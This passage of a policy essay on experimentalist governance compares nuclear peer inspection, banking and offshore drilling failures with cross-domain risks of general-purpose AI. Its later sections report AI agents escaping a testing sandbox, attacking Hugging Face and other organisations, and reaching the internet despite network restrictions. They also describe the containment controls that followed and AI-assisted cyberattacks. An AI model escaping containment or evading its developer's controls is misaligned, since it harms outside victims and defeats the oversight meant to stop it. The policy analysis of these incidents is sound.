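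This deals with uncertainty better than it deals with Battistoni's point about profit. Sabel and Victor themselves note that the chemical company DuPont broke with its industry to call for a phase-out, and that it made most of its money from other chemicals. Once one large firm had moved, its competitors had to follow or fall behind. An oil company has no comparable other business, so it has much less reason to help a committee find a replacement for its product. Because there is only one ozone layer, nobody can check how the same firms would have behaved under a treaty with fixed targets and no committees.

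## Under what conditions does it work, and when has it failed?

Regulators can count cases of food poisoning and child neglect to see whether they become rarer, but nuclear meltdowns are too rare and destructive to learn from in this way. Sabel and Simon note that regimes for preventing catastrophes therefore emphasise event notification, the duty to report small anomalies that may be symptoms of a bigger fault. American nuclear power is the closest precedent for managing rare disasters through such reporting. Investment banks before 2008 and offshore oil companies before 2010 also had wide discretion over their own risks, and disaster followed in both industries.

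### How nuclear plants came to police one another

Nuclear operators have much less freedom than food processors. A plant must satisfy demanding design requirements before it can run. Its operator must then tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about every significant event that could be dangerous, from an interruption in power generation to equipment that deteriorates unexpectedly. NRC staff assess the reports and warn other operators about hazards they may share. If a noncritical valve fails at one plant, a warning can lead other plants to inspect similar valves, some of which may be essential to safety. Peer reviewers then check how each plant responded.

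Operators would probably share less if sharing were voluntary. A plant pays to investigate an anomaly, but the lesson may be worth more to other plants, and the plant that paid can't easily charge them for it. Joseph Rees, whose history of the industry Sabel and Simon draw on, found that managers used to resist paying engineers to solve problems that had not happened yet.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor core melted, changed the industry's attitude. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. The best short account of INPO is in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The commission considered INPO as a model for the oil industry. The chapter describes teams of about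 twenty inspectors who spent two weeks at each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for a single inspection. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it avoided the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors.

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them the grades for every site. Any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes an executive who called the method "management by embarrassment".

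The public does not see these grades. At first, INPO sent its evaluations to the whole industry, but its inspectors softened their wording because chief executives were nervous about the risks of such reports. INPO then began giving each evaluation only to the plant's owner, and a later head of INPO said this made discussions more candid. Lessons that might help other plants go on a members' website without the name of the plant they came from.

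American chicken plants improved when regulators prepared to name the weaker ones, because publicity put pressure on them through their customers. INPO relied instead on a private meeting of executives who already understood the grades and had strong reasons to care about them. The privacy that allows this candour also prevents outsiders from checking INPO's judgements.

A poor rating from INPO is expensive as well as embarrassing, because the industry's mutual insurer sees INPO's evaluations and charges poorly rated plants more. The insurer also requires operators to belong to INPO or prove that they have equivalent oversight, and as of 2011 no operator had ever left INPO. INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can, and according to NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), if INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must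 make sure that the NRC finds out.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how these powers combine. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. Peer pressure alone failed for years, even though the industry had an unusually strong motive to apply it. Repeated visits, letters and a private meeting with the owner's chief executive achieved little. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan to restart it. Several of the owner's top managers lost their jobs in 1988.

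That motive came from shared vulnerability. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives after Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak explain that electricity can come from other sources, so one accident could lead a government to close every nuclear plant. Several European countries decided to abandon nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Utilities also had little to gain from taking risks while regulators controlled their revenue.

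But more plants now sell power in wholesale markets. A nuclear plant cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run when Taylor and Wolak were writing, and the wholesale price in Texas had reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. An owner with a safety concern during such a spike has a strong reason to keep the plant running.

### A good record with several possible causes

The United States has had no major nuclear power accident since Three Mile Island. The NRC also counts "precursors", events that create at least a one-in-a-million chance of damage to a reactor core or raise the chance by that much. It found 74 between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the count began. But sixteen precursors in the last three of those years involved emergency diesel generators, matching the highest number for any three-year period. Emergency reactor shutdowns also rose in late 2023 and early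 2024 after two years of record lows. The precursor count is a total, so it can fall just because reactors close. The NRC and INPO also wrote this account of their own work.

It is harder to tell how much of the record is due to plants policing one another. Taylor and Wolak cite an analysis by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, who found that the risk of an unplanned outage was already falling at American plants before 1979. It fell faster afterwards, with the largest reductions at plants where the risk had been highest. This is consistent with INPO helping or shaming the laggards. But in the same period the NRC changed its oversight, fewer companies came to run most of the plants, and some state regulators began to reward owners for keeping their reactors running. Every American operator belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with.

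The regime also missed at least one serious warning. In the early 2000s, rust particles kept clogging filters at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and staff replaced the filters every two days for two years. They didn't know that the industry standard was every two months, information that would have exposed the problem. Other staff eventually found that a metal barrier that contained radioactive material had corroded from six and a half inches thick to about half an inch. In 2003, after several leaks had corroded reactor components, INPO began sending teams to plants to look for this kind of damage.

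### Banks that assessed their own risks

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities firms, began a voluntary programme that left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks using their own models. Firms such as Bear Stearns bought mortgage-backed securities largely with borrowed money and failed to allow for what a sharp fall in house prices would do to those securities. As *Changing Business as Usual* recounts, the SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008.

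The arrangement formally resembled management-based regulation, since each firm analysed its own hazards under a regulator's supervision. But banking had no counterpart to INPO, so no bank had to defend its model to experts from other banks. Such a review might not have helped anyway, because if every bank's model made the same assumption about house prices, a reviewer from another bank would see nothing unusual in it.

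Banks also had little reason to police one another. Taylor and Wolak point out that people regard finance as essential to the economy, so the government was unlikely to shut down other banks because one behaved recklessly. Risky mortgage investments paid well for years, whereas a utility with regulated revenue gained little from running a dangerous plant. When the losses came, limited liability protected shareholders from losing more than they had invested, and the public bore part of the cost.

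A supervisor can make up for weak peer pressure by overruling a firm, but supervisors did not always try. In 2006 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had the power to object to the risks Citigroup was building up off its balance sheet, but did not use it. Taylor and Wolak suspect that regulators had grown too close to the large banks, though they acknowledge that the hard evidence concerns Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored mortgage company. Fannie Mae found jobs for the friends and relatives of elected officials, and paid well-known economists for work arguing that it posed no serious risk to taxpayers.

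### What was missing in the Gulf of Mexico

An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers on 20 April 2010 and led to the largest oil spill in US waters. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement to seal the well.

Federal rules did not cover some of the most important decisions. *Changing Business as Usual* found no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and none for the pressure test that shows whether oil and gas are leaking in. Halliburton's cement mixture had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, but its managers let the work go ahead. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, found that the industry and the authorities had also relied too heavily on the blowout preventer, a device for sealing a well in an emergency. Nuclear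 operators can adapt many of their practices but must meet mandatory requirements for the main barriers against disaster, whereas offshore companies had discretion over some of those barriers.

The regulator at the centre, the Minerals Management Service, was also weak. It had too few trained staff, and it collected revenue from the offshore drilling it oversaw. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the commission recommended moving safety oversight to a new, independent agency, because pressure to increase production and revenue could compromise that oversight.

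The regulator relied heavily for technical standards on the American Petroleum Institute (API), which was also the industry's main lobbyist. Industry representatives told the commission that API's safety standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily meet. API opposed changes to accident reporting that would have helped identify risks. For years it also resisted a rule requiring every company to have a complete safety management system. The government announced such a rule in September 2010, almost two decades after Britain adopted a similar approach. INPO, in contrast, does not lobby, to protect its credibility as an inspector.

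The Deepwater Horizon disaster is poor evidence against experimentalism, because American offshore drilling had so little of it. Companies had discretion, but nobody made them explain how they used it, and nobody compared the results effectively. There were plenty of results to compare. Operators in the US part of the Gulf of Mexico lost control of wells 79 times between 1996 and 2009. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places.

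BP had trouble learning even from its own accidents. After three dangerous failures at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, its chief executive told staff that the company would learn from them. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed fifteen people, and investigators found that BP had never reviewed its refineries worldwide to make the changes needed after Grangemouth. Yet the company reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999. It had concentrated on preventing injuries to individual workers and given much less attention to the maintenance and design problems that cause explosions.

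People must also be willing to report weak signals. In March 2010, a few weeks before the blowout, researchers surveyed the Deepwater Horizon's crew at Transocean's request. About 46 per cent of respondents said that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

### When regulators choose to experiment

In research on the European Union, Sabel and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin proposed two conditions under which officials use experimentalist methods instead of simply giving orders. The first is strategic uncertainty, which means the parties do not know the best solution, or even exactly what they should aim for. The second is polyarchy, a distribution of power in which no single actor can impose its preferred solution. A government that knows what it wants and can impose it has little reason to invite others to try something else.

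Bernardo Rangoni examined these conditions in EU energy regulation in *Architecture and policymaking* (2017). He found that officials can use the same formal procedures in a more experimentalist or a more hierarchical way. Their approach depended on how uncertain they were and whether anyone could impose a solution in practice, whatever their legal powers. Rangoni suggests that uncertainty and dispersed power may together be sufficient to produce experimentalist policymaking. He and Emmanuelle Mathieu later compared electricity and telecommunications, treating the balance between experimentalism and hierarchy as a matter of degree.

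Experimentalist governance might make itself unnecessary if it works, because once officials have learned the best solution, they could write it into law and stop comparing alternatives. In *Is Experimentalist Governance Self-Limiting or Self-Reinforcing?* (2019), Rangoni and Zeitlin looked for this pattern in EU electricity regulation since the 1990s. Researchers had regarded pricing for cross-border use of electricity networks as a return to hierarchy, but Rangoni and Zeitlin found that experimentalist methods had never disappeared there. In the rules on access to those networks, officials built new solutions around earlier ones and treated none as final. The 2017 study also found that uncertainty came and went in cycles rather than steadily declining.

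These findings help predict whether officials will adopt the approach and keep using it, but they don't show that it gave Europeans cheaper or more reliable electricity than hierarchy would have. Officials may also keep experimenting because they cannot agree, even when a firm decision would serve the public better.

### Hierarchy, poverty and property

The political scientist Tanja Börzel doubts that much of the EU's version of experimentalism is new, and argues that hierarchy still plays a part in it. Governments may cooperate mainly because a higher authority could act if they did not. Sabel and Zeitlin reply that this threat differs from that of a conventional superior, which threatens to impose its own solution if the parties fail to agree. Under strategic uncertainty, the authority has no good solution to impose, so it relies on a penalty default.

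American nuclear power gives each side some support. The NRC depends on operators to find the best way to run every plant because it doesn't know this itself. But it can recognize certain designs and practices as unacceptable, and it shut down Peach Bottom as any ordinary regulator might have. Experimentalists can accept this mixture if they don't credit peer learning with all of the results.

Democratic control is a separate problem. Fossum (2012) argues in *Reflections on experimentalist governance* that nobody can assess what the approach contributes to democracy without paying more attention to elected representatives. INPO illustrates his concern, because people who live near a plant cannot find out its grade or vote out the inspectors.

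Congress gave American states wide discretion over cash welfare in 1996. In a 2008 article, "Laboratories of Destitution", the legal scholar David Super argued that decentralised antipoverty policy had harmed the people who depended on it. He prefers programmes with simple rules, such as food stamps. Sabel and Simon answer that food stamps work as far as they go because they meet one simple need, and only meagrely. A family may also need job training, medical care or help with a disabled child, and no simple rule can determine the right combination.

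Sabel and Simon also find fault with the housing vouchers that Super admires. Officials still have to set the voucher's value, and landlords turn tenants away if it is too low or pocket the difference if it is too high. Sabel and Simon want caseworkers to exercise discretion in teams and explain their decisions to colleagues.

This is a good defence of tailored services, but it assumes that the local unit wants to help. A state that would rather spend less on poor people can use its discretion to do so, and the people who lose out seldom have much political power. A defender might say, perhaps fairly in this case, that discretion without peer review was never experimentalism. But if experimentalists dismiss every failure on those grounds, no evidence can count against experimentalism.

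Experimentalist governance also has difficulty with wealthy opponents, who have the power to block change. In the Boston Review debate on climate policy, the political scientist Jessica Green argues that owners of polluting assets will fight any reform that threatens the value of their property and their way of life. She wants governments to resolve that conflict through detailed laws or, if those fail, regulation or nationalisation, before they experiment. Battistoni also puts the fight against the fossil fuel industry first. The activist Catherine Coleman Flowers adds that there are limits to what communities can achieve locally when states and rich corporations work against them.

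Sabel and Victor reply that people work out their interests partly by discovering what is feasible. Most car makers opposed decarbonisation until about 2010, but by 2020 many were competing to build electric cars, in part because regulators had pushed them to invest in the technology. California's air regulators started solving problems while they were still in conflict with the car industry. They argued with manufacturers for decades and revised their standards as both sides learned what was possible. Sabel and Victor also doubt that nationalisation would end the conflict, since few state-owned oil companies have led the way in cleaner energy.

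Later events weakened another of Sabel and Victor's examples. Arizona's regulators voted in late 2020 to require fully clean electricity by 2050. Sabel and Victor took the vote as a sign that the utilities had accepted the inevitable, but the regulators rejected the final rules in January 2022. Green's objection is strongest for owners who, unlike car makers, cannot convert their assets, such as the oil companies that Battistoni contrasted with CFC makers.

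### Six conditions for success

The literature and the cases suggest six conditions for experimentalist governance to work. Shared uncertainty, dispersed power and real consequences for refusal come from the literature. Comparable units, visible failures and survivable failures are inferences from the cases. A handful of industries is too few to prove that all six are necessary.

Shared uncertainty means that none of the main parties can be confident that it knows the best solution. Where a sound method is already known, a fixed rule is quicker and safer. For example, Halliburton should not have used cement that had failed its tests, and knowing that required no experiment.

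Power is dispersed when neither the centre nor any local unit can get its own way. An all-powerful centre tends to give orders and stop listening. If the local units are too strong, they can write the standards to suit themselves, as oil companies did through the American Petroleum Institute (API).

Firms must also be worse off refusing than taking part. A nuclear operator that left INPO could lose its insurance, whereas joining the SEC's programme was voluntary for investment banks. The threat of a penalty must be believable too. A government can credibly threaten to close all its nuclear plants, but few people would believe a threat to close all its banks.

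Units are comparable when their work is similar enough for a difference in results to be informative. Replacing a filter every two days looks alarming only when compared with another plant that replaces it every two months. The measure must also track the real danger, which BP's injury rate did not. And comparison reveals little if all the units miss the same risk, as the banks did with house prices.

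Failures are visible if small ones come to light before large ones happen. Laboratory tests can detect salmonella within days, and nuclear operators must report equipment faults even if nobody has been hurt. By contrast, losses on bad mortgages stayed hidden while house prices kept rising. Visibility also depends on protecting people who report problems, since a dangerous rig can look safe if its crew is afraid to report hazards.

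Failures are survivable if people can correct a mistake before it does unacceptable or irreversible harm. The nuclear industry only partly meets this condition. Operators can learn from a blocked filter or a broken generator, but nobody would let them learn by trial and error how much damage a reactor core can take. Mandatory design requirements reduce the chance that an ordinary mistake turns into a meltdown, and operators must experiment within those requirements.

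## Which risks of general-purpose AI belong to no single domain?

Specific institutions are already responsible for dealing with many of the harms AI can cause. Suppose a hospital buys software that reads X-rays, and the software misses small tumours. Radiologists can discover this by comparing its readings with later diagnoses. The hospital can stop using it, the manufacturer can retrain it, and the medical device regulator can take it off the market. Credit scoring is similar. American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why, and financial regulators can examine a lender's scoring method. Regulators don't always do this work well, but no new AI law is needed to assign it.

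A risk can belong to a single domain even when the product runs on a general-purpose model. If a hospital's AI assistant recommends the wrong doses because the hospital gave it an outdated drug list, the hospital can supply the current one. Other risks cross domains, so no single sector regulator can both see and correct them. There are at least five kinds of cross-domain risk, and one incident can involve several.

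### The same flaw in every product

A general-purpose model might sometimes drop the word "not" when it summarises long documents. A hospital's summary could then recommend a drug that the patient must not take, and an insurer's summary could list a loss as covered when the policy excludes it. The medical and insurance regulators would each see a faulty product in their own sector, and would have little reason to suspect the model that the hospital and the insurer share. The hospital and the insurer could add checks or change supplier, but only the developer could retrain the model.

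Researchers call this dependence on a shared system algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring method can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements. Suppose ten employers screen applicants independently, and each wrongly rejects a good applicant 20 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. In theory, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises it, sharing a model makes errors perfectly correlated. If all ten employers use the same model in the same way, the chance that they all reject her is therefore one in five.

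Buying from different developers should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models also shared many errors with one another, even when their companies and designs differed. Hospitals and banks that each choose the best model they can find may therefore end up with models that make the same mistakes.

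Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects. If two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly and their successes are unrelated, both will be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they will succeed or fail together on 68 per cent. But if 80 per cent of the questions are easy for every model and the rest are too hard for any, the two models will succeed or fail together on every question, even with no other connection between them.

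Difficulty alone doesn't explain why two models would pick the same wrong answer, though a question may contain a particularly tempting one. The patient suffers either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. A hospital could look for a model trained differently if the models share a flaw in their training data, but it needs a doctor to check the cases if they are just hard. Using different models need not reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* discusses work by Black and colleagues, who found that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people.

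Shared flaws weaken the comparisons that experimentalist governance depends on. A peer reviewer from another hospital will see nothing odd in an error that her own hospital's model also makes. Before 2008, the investment banks' models shared a flaw of this kind in how they treated house prices.

### One capability, any target

A model that can find and exploit software weaknesses is as useful against an airline as against a hospital, so an attacker can choose which sector to target and switch to another the next day.

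Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks that used AI, with incidents in several sectors. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combined software for authorised security testing with either cheap open models, which anyone can download, or access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC stressed that the weaknesses the attackers exploited were not new. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which left less room for error at organisations that neglected basic security.

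Reports of data breaches through unauthorised access rose quickly in Japan. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission received 166 in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in those 16 days. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts the total since April at 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. Within a few days in late October, possible leaks came to light at a life insurer, a discount retailer, a video game publisher, a university hospital, a restaurant chain and an airline.

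The Japanese data do not show how much of the increase was due to AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the regulator's figures do not record AI use. The figures are also provisional. A company and its contractor may both report the same breach, and breaches are counted in the month they were reported, not the month of the attack. The figure of 260 million people affected counts some people several times, since Japan has fewer than half that many inhabitants. Even so, double counting could explain a fivefold jump in the daily rate only if it became far more common in October.

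The commission could see the surge because it receives reports from an unusually broad range of industries. But its count leaves out banks, insurers and telecoms companies, which report through other ministries.

Sector regulators could stop many of the attacks by making their own firms fix known weaknesses, and this is probably the quickest remedy available. But it would do nothing about the source of the attacks. A developer can block dangerous requests and close accounts on a model that it runs, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The police can prosecute the attackers if they can find them. A hospital regulator can punish a hospital for poor security but has no authority over the model that the attacker used.

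### Harms too small for any sector to notice

Some harms are serious in total but spread too thinly for any one regulator to notice, partly because each sector's share is small compared with the normal variation in complaints. When complaints arrive independently, their yearly number usually varies by about its square root. Suppose that each of twenty sectors normally receives 2,000 complaints a year about bad advice, and that a new model adds 30 to each. Each sector's total normally varies by about 45, so the increase would look like chance. The combined total is normally 40,000 and varies by about 200. The extra 600 complaints are three times that variation, so an analyst who could see them all would probably investigate.

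OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people. The estimate does not measure harm caused by the chatbot, but a slight change in how the model responds to these people could affect many lives. A school or clinic might see only one or two cases and have no reason to connect them with cases elsewhere.

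Experimentalist governance looks well suited to this problem, because its centre is meant to compare reports that local units can't interpret alone. But pooling reports works only if the sectors count similar things and record whether AI was involved. Most complaint forms have no field for the model a product uses. News coverage can also prompt many complaints at once, which makes the normal variation larger than the square root of the expected count.

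Harms spread thinly across sectors are easy to allege as well as to miss. For example, anyone can claim that a model is making people worse at their jobs and explain the lack of evidence by saying that the effect is too small to see in any one sector. A regulator should want evidence pooled across sectors before acting on such a claim, and somebody needs the authority to collect it.

### Failures between agents

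An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, often using other software, with little human direction. Agents increasingly deal with other agents, which can have different owners. Suppose a traveller's agent tries to book a flight, the payment is slow, and the agent retries several times. The bank's agent treats the repeated attempts as fraud and freezes the card, and the airline's agent treats them as high demand and raises the price. Each agent has done roughly what its owner wanted, and a regulator who tested them one at a time might pass all three.

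In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler setting in which agents work together for the same organisation. Developers had trained each agent to behave safely on its own, but teams of these agents acted less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Psychologists have studied the same tendency in human bystanders since the 1960s, and sociologists have found something like it in the organisational failures behind the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

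Letting the agents discuss their work in a group chat or criticise each other's did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. The food authority in the bakery example similarly made a named crew responsible for shared equipment.

A company can deal with much of this problem itself by appointing a safety lead for its own agents. That is harder when the agents belong to a traveller, a bank and an airline, since none of them can give orders to the other two. All three could rely on a single shared agent, but that would bring back the danger of a shared flaw. A regulator who removes one cross-domain risk may therefore increase another.

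The experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues can't show how often such failures happen in real commerce, but it casts doubt on the common safety practice of testing each model separately and assuming that a group of safe models will be safe.

### Danger before release

Sector regulators generally start work when a product enters use. By then, its developer may have spent months training and testing the underlying model, and models can cause harm during those months.

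In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from the outside world. Hundreds of agents escaped and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the main participant was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. No sector regulator would have reviewed that model, because it was not going to be used in any sector.

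OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and announced stronger controls on 18 August. The next escape came about a month later, on 20 September, when an agent working on a search task found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI admitted that the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions", as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

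The company described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains its frontier models, the most capable ones, without live internet access, and has its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. A central control system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system operates on the computers that run the model, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job forgot to include a way to stop it. The output also stops if the control system fails.

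This is a large improvement on two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody or something gives the order. In September, most of the delay came after a person had started to investigate. OpenAI has addressed part of that delay by automatically stopping a job if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. An escape that the monitors miss could still continue for days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026) reports that in October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

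The victims also came from different sectors. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Kahn reports that some incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia. A victim may learn of an escape before the developer does. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) notes that OpenAI, by its own account, discovered its loss of control in July only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

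OpenAI had anticipated this kind of danger. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company planned to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach that level in cybersecurity. But under the framework, only people inside the company could stop the work. OpenAI's leaders could accept or reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, with oversight from a committee of the company's board.

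California's SB 53, a law aimed at frontier developers, did not cover the July attack. State officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

In November, the attorney general sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and broader. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators full details. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true or whether the laws apply. A lawsuit can punish a developer or force it to change its practices, but this one came four months after the attack.

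### Who sees the risk and who can act

The table shows who is likely to see each kind of risk first, who can fix it and who has legal power over it.

| Risk | Who sees it first | Who can fix it | Who has legal power over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same flaw in many products | Users and deployers, each in their own product | The developer; deployers can add checks or switch models | Sector regulators over each product; in the EU, also the European Commission over the developer |
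| Capability that works against any sector | Victims, then agencies that collect reports from many sectors | Developers, for models they run themselves; possible victims, by improving their security | Police and courts over attackers; privacy and sector regulators over victims |
| Harm spread thinly across sectors | Whoever can combine the data, often the developer | Usually the developer | Sector regulators, each over a small part; consumer protection agencies in some cases |
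| Failure between agents | The person or firm that loses out | The agents' owners, if they can agree on rules | Sector regulators over each owner, but often nobody over the interaction |
| Danger before release | The developer or an outside victim | The developer | Courts and prosecutors under general law; AI regulators if the incident meets their thresholds |

The developer can fix or reduce four of the five risks, but a sector regulator usually has power over the deployer instead. A bank regulator could ask every bank to demand better terms from the developer. That might work if banks were the developer's most important customers, but a general-purpose developer has customers in every industry and can refuse the demands of one.

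### Europe's move from purpose to systemic risk

European lawmakers ran into this problem while writing the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider described in its instructions and sales material. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed others as high-risk, including AI in products that already needed safety approval and AI for listed purposes in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Chatbots would mostly have to tell people they were talking to a machine, and most other systems would face no new duties.

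Sorting AI systems by purpose works well for tools that read X-rays or score credit. A medical tool and a film recommendation system may use similar methods, but an error in the medical tool is far more dangerous. Sorting by purpose also lets each sector's regulator apply what it already knows.

The 2021 draft did not mention general-purpose models, and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers could no longer treat them as a minor exception. A model that can write a poem, screen a job applicant or explain a medical test has no single intended purpose. Classifying it as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring or medicine would have required its developer to prepare for every listed use, including many that would never happen. Regulating only the firms that put the model to a high-risk use would have placed the duties on firms that cannot inspect its training data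 or retrain it. Some dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, also don't depend on any business adopting the model for a listed purpose.

The final Act of 2024 kept the purpose-based categories and added separate duties for general-purpose models. All developers of these models must give information to firms that build on them, with some exceptions for open models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the most advanced capabilities and to serious effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer to the products people use. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, regardless of its intended use. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary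 Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply.

The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger. It is easy to determine before anyone knows how people will use a model, but smaller models can also be dangerous, so the Commission can add models below the threshold. More importantly, the Commission, through its AI Office, now has authority over the developer without first having to identify a sector. This authority most directly addresses shared flaws and capabilities that work against any target.

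The Act's systemic-risk category fits the other risks less well. A thinly spread harm may never look serious enough to count as systemic. The Act's preamble mentions the effects of interaction between systems, but the Act places duties on each developer separately, so nobody is clearly responsible for a failure between agents from three companies. The Act also excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Developers must consider risks from developing the systemic-risk models they sell, but a research model that never goes on sale, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, seems to fall outside the category.

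## Can sector regulators govern a model that every sector uses?

The simplest way to apply experimentalist governance to AI is to start with a country's existing regulators. Health, finance, transport and other sector regulators would be the local units, and a central team would be the centre. They would agree on framework goals, such as the safe and fair use of AI, and the central team would look for risks that several regulators share. Each regulator would also act as the centre for the hospitals, banks or railways it oversees, most of which deploy AI but do not develop it.

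### The case for regulating uses

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. Rules about knives vary by setting. Airports keep knives out of aircraft cabins, hospitals count scalpels so that none stays inside a patient, and youth camps set age limits. No single agency could write all these rules well, and Coglianese and Crum conclude that no single law or regulator will be enough for general-purpose AI either.

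The same mistake can be trivial or serious depending on who receives it. An experienced lawyer should notice when a model has invented a court case, but a prisoner representing himself probably won't. A regulator of legal services is more likely than an engineer testing the model to think of the prisoner.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) go further in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, arguing that the model itself is usually a poor thing to regulate. Tools for hiring, lending and screening tenants raise similar worries about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover them. But a general-purpose model can also write children's stories and computer code, and these uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Rules based on such features apply widely but include little that is specific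 to any particular harm. Tests of the bare model have a similar weakness, because its behaviour can change greatly once a company adapts it and gives it to staff or customers.

Technical definitions are also easy to get around. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Wang and colleagues describe how seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which may be just as risky.

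Another advantage of regulating uses is that much of the law already exists. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) point out in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* that companies already had to obey the law when they used data mining and statistical models in regulated fields. A bank that replaces its scoring formula with a chatbot is still subject to a ban on discrimination.

Wang and colleagues accept rules aimed at the technology as a last resort, under three conditions: regulating the use must be impractical; the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits must outweigh its costs. They say bioweapons and loss of control over advanced AI may justify such rules, because waiting for evidence of harm could mean waiting too long. They also reject any general exemption for developers, who are few, powerful and still in control of the core of their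 systems. So although they favor regulating uses, they expect somebody to have authority over the developer in some cases.

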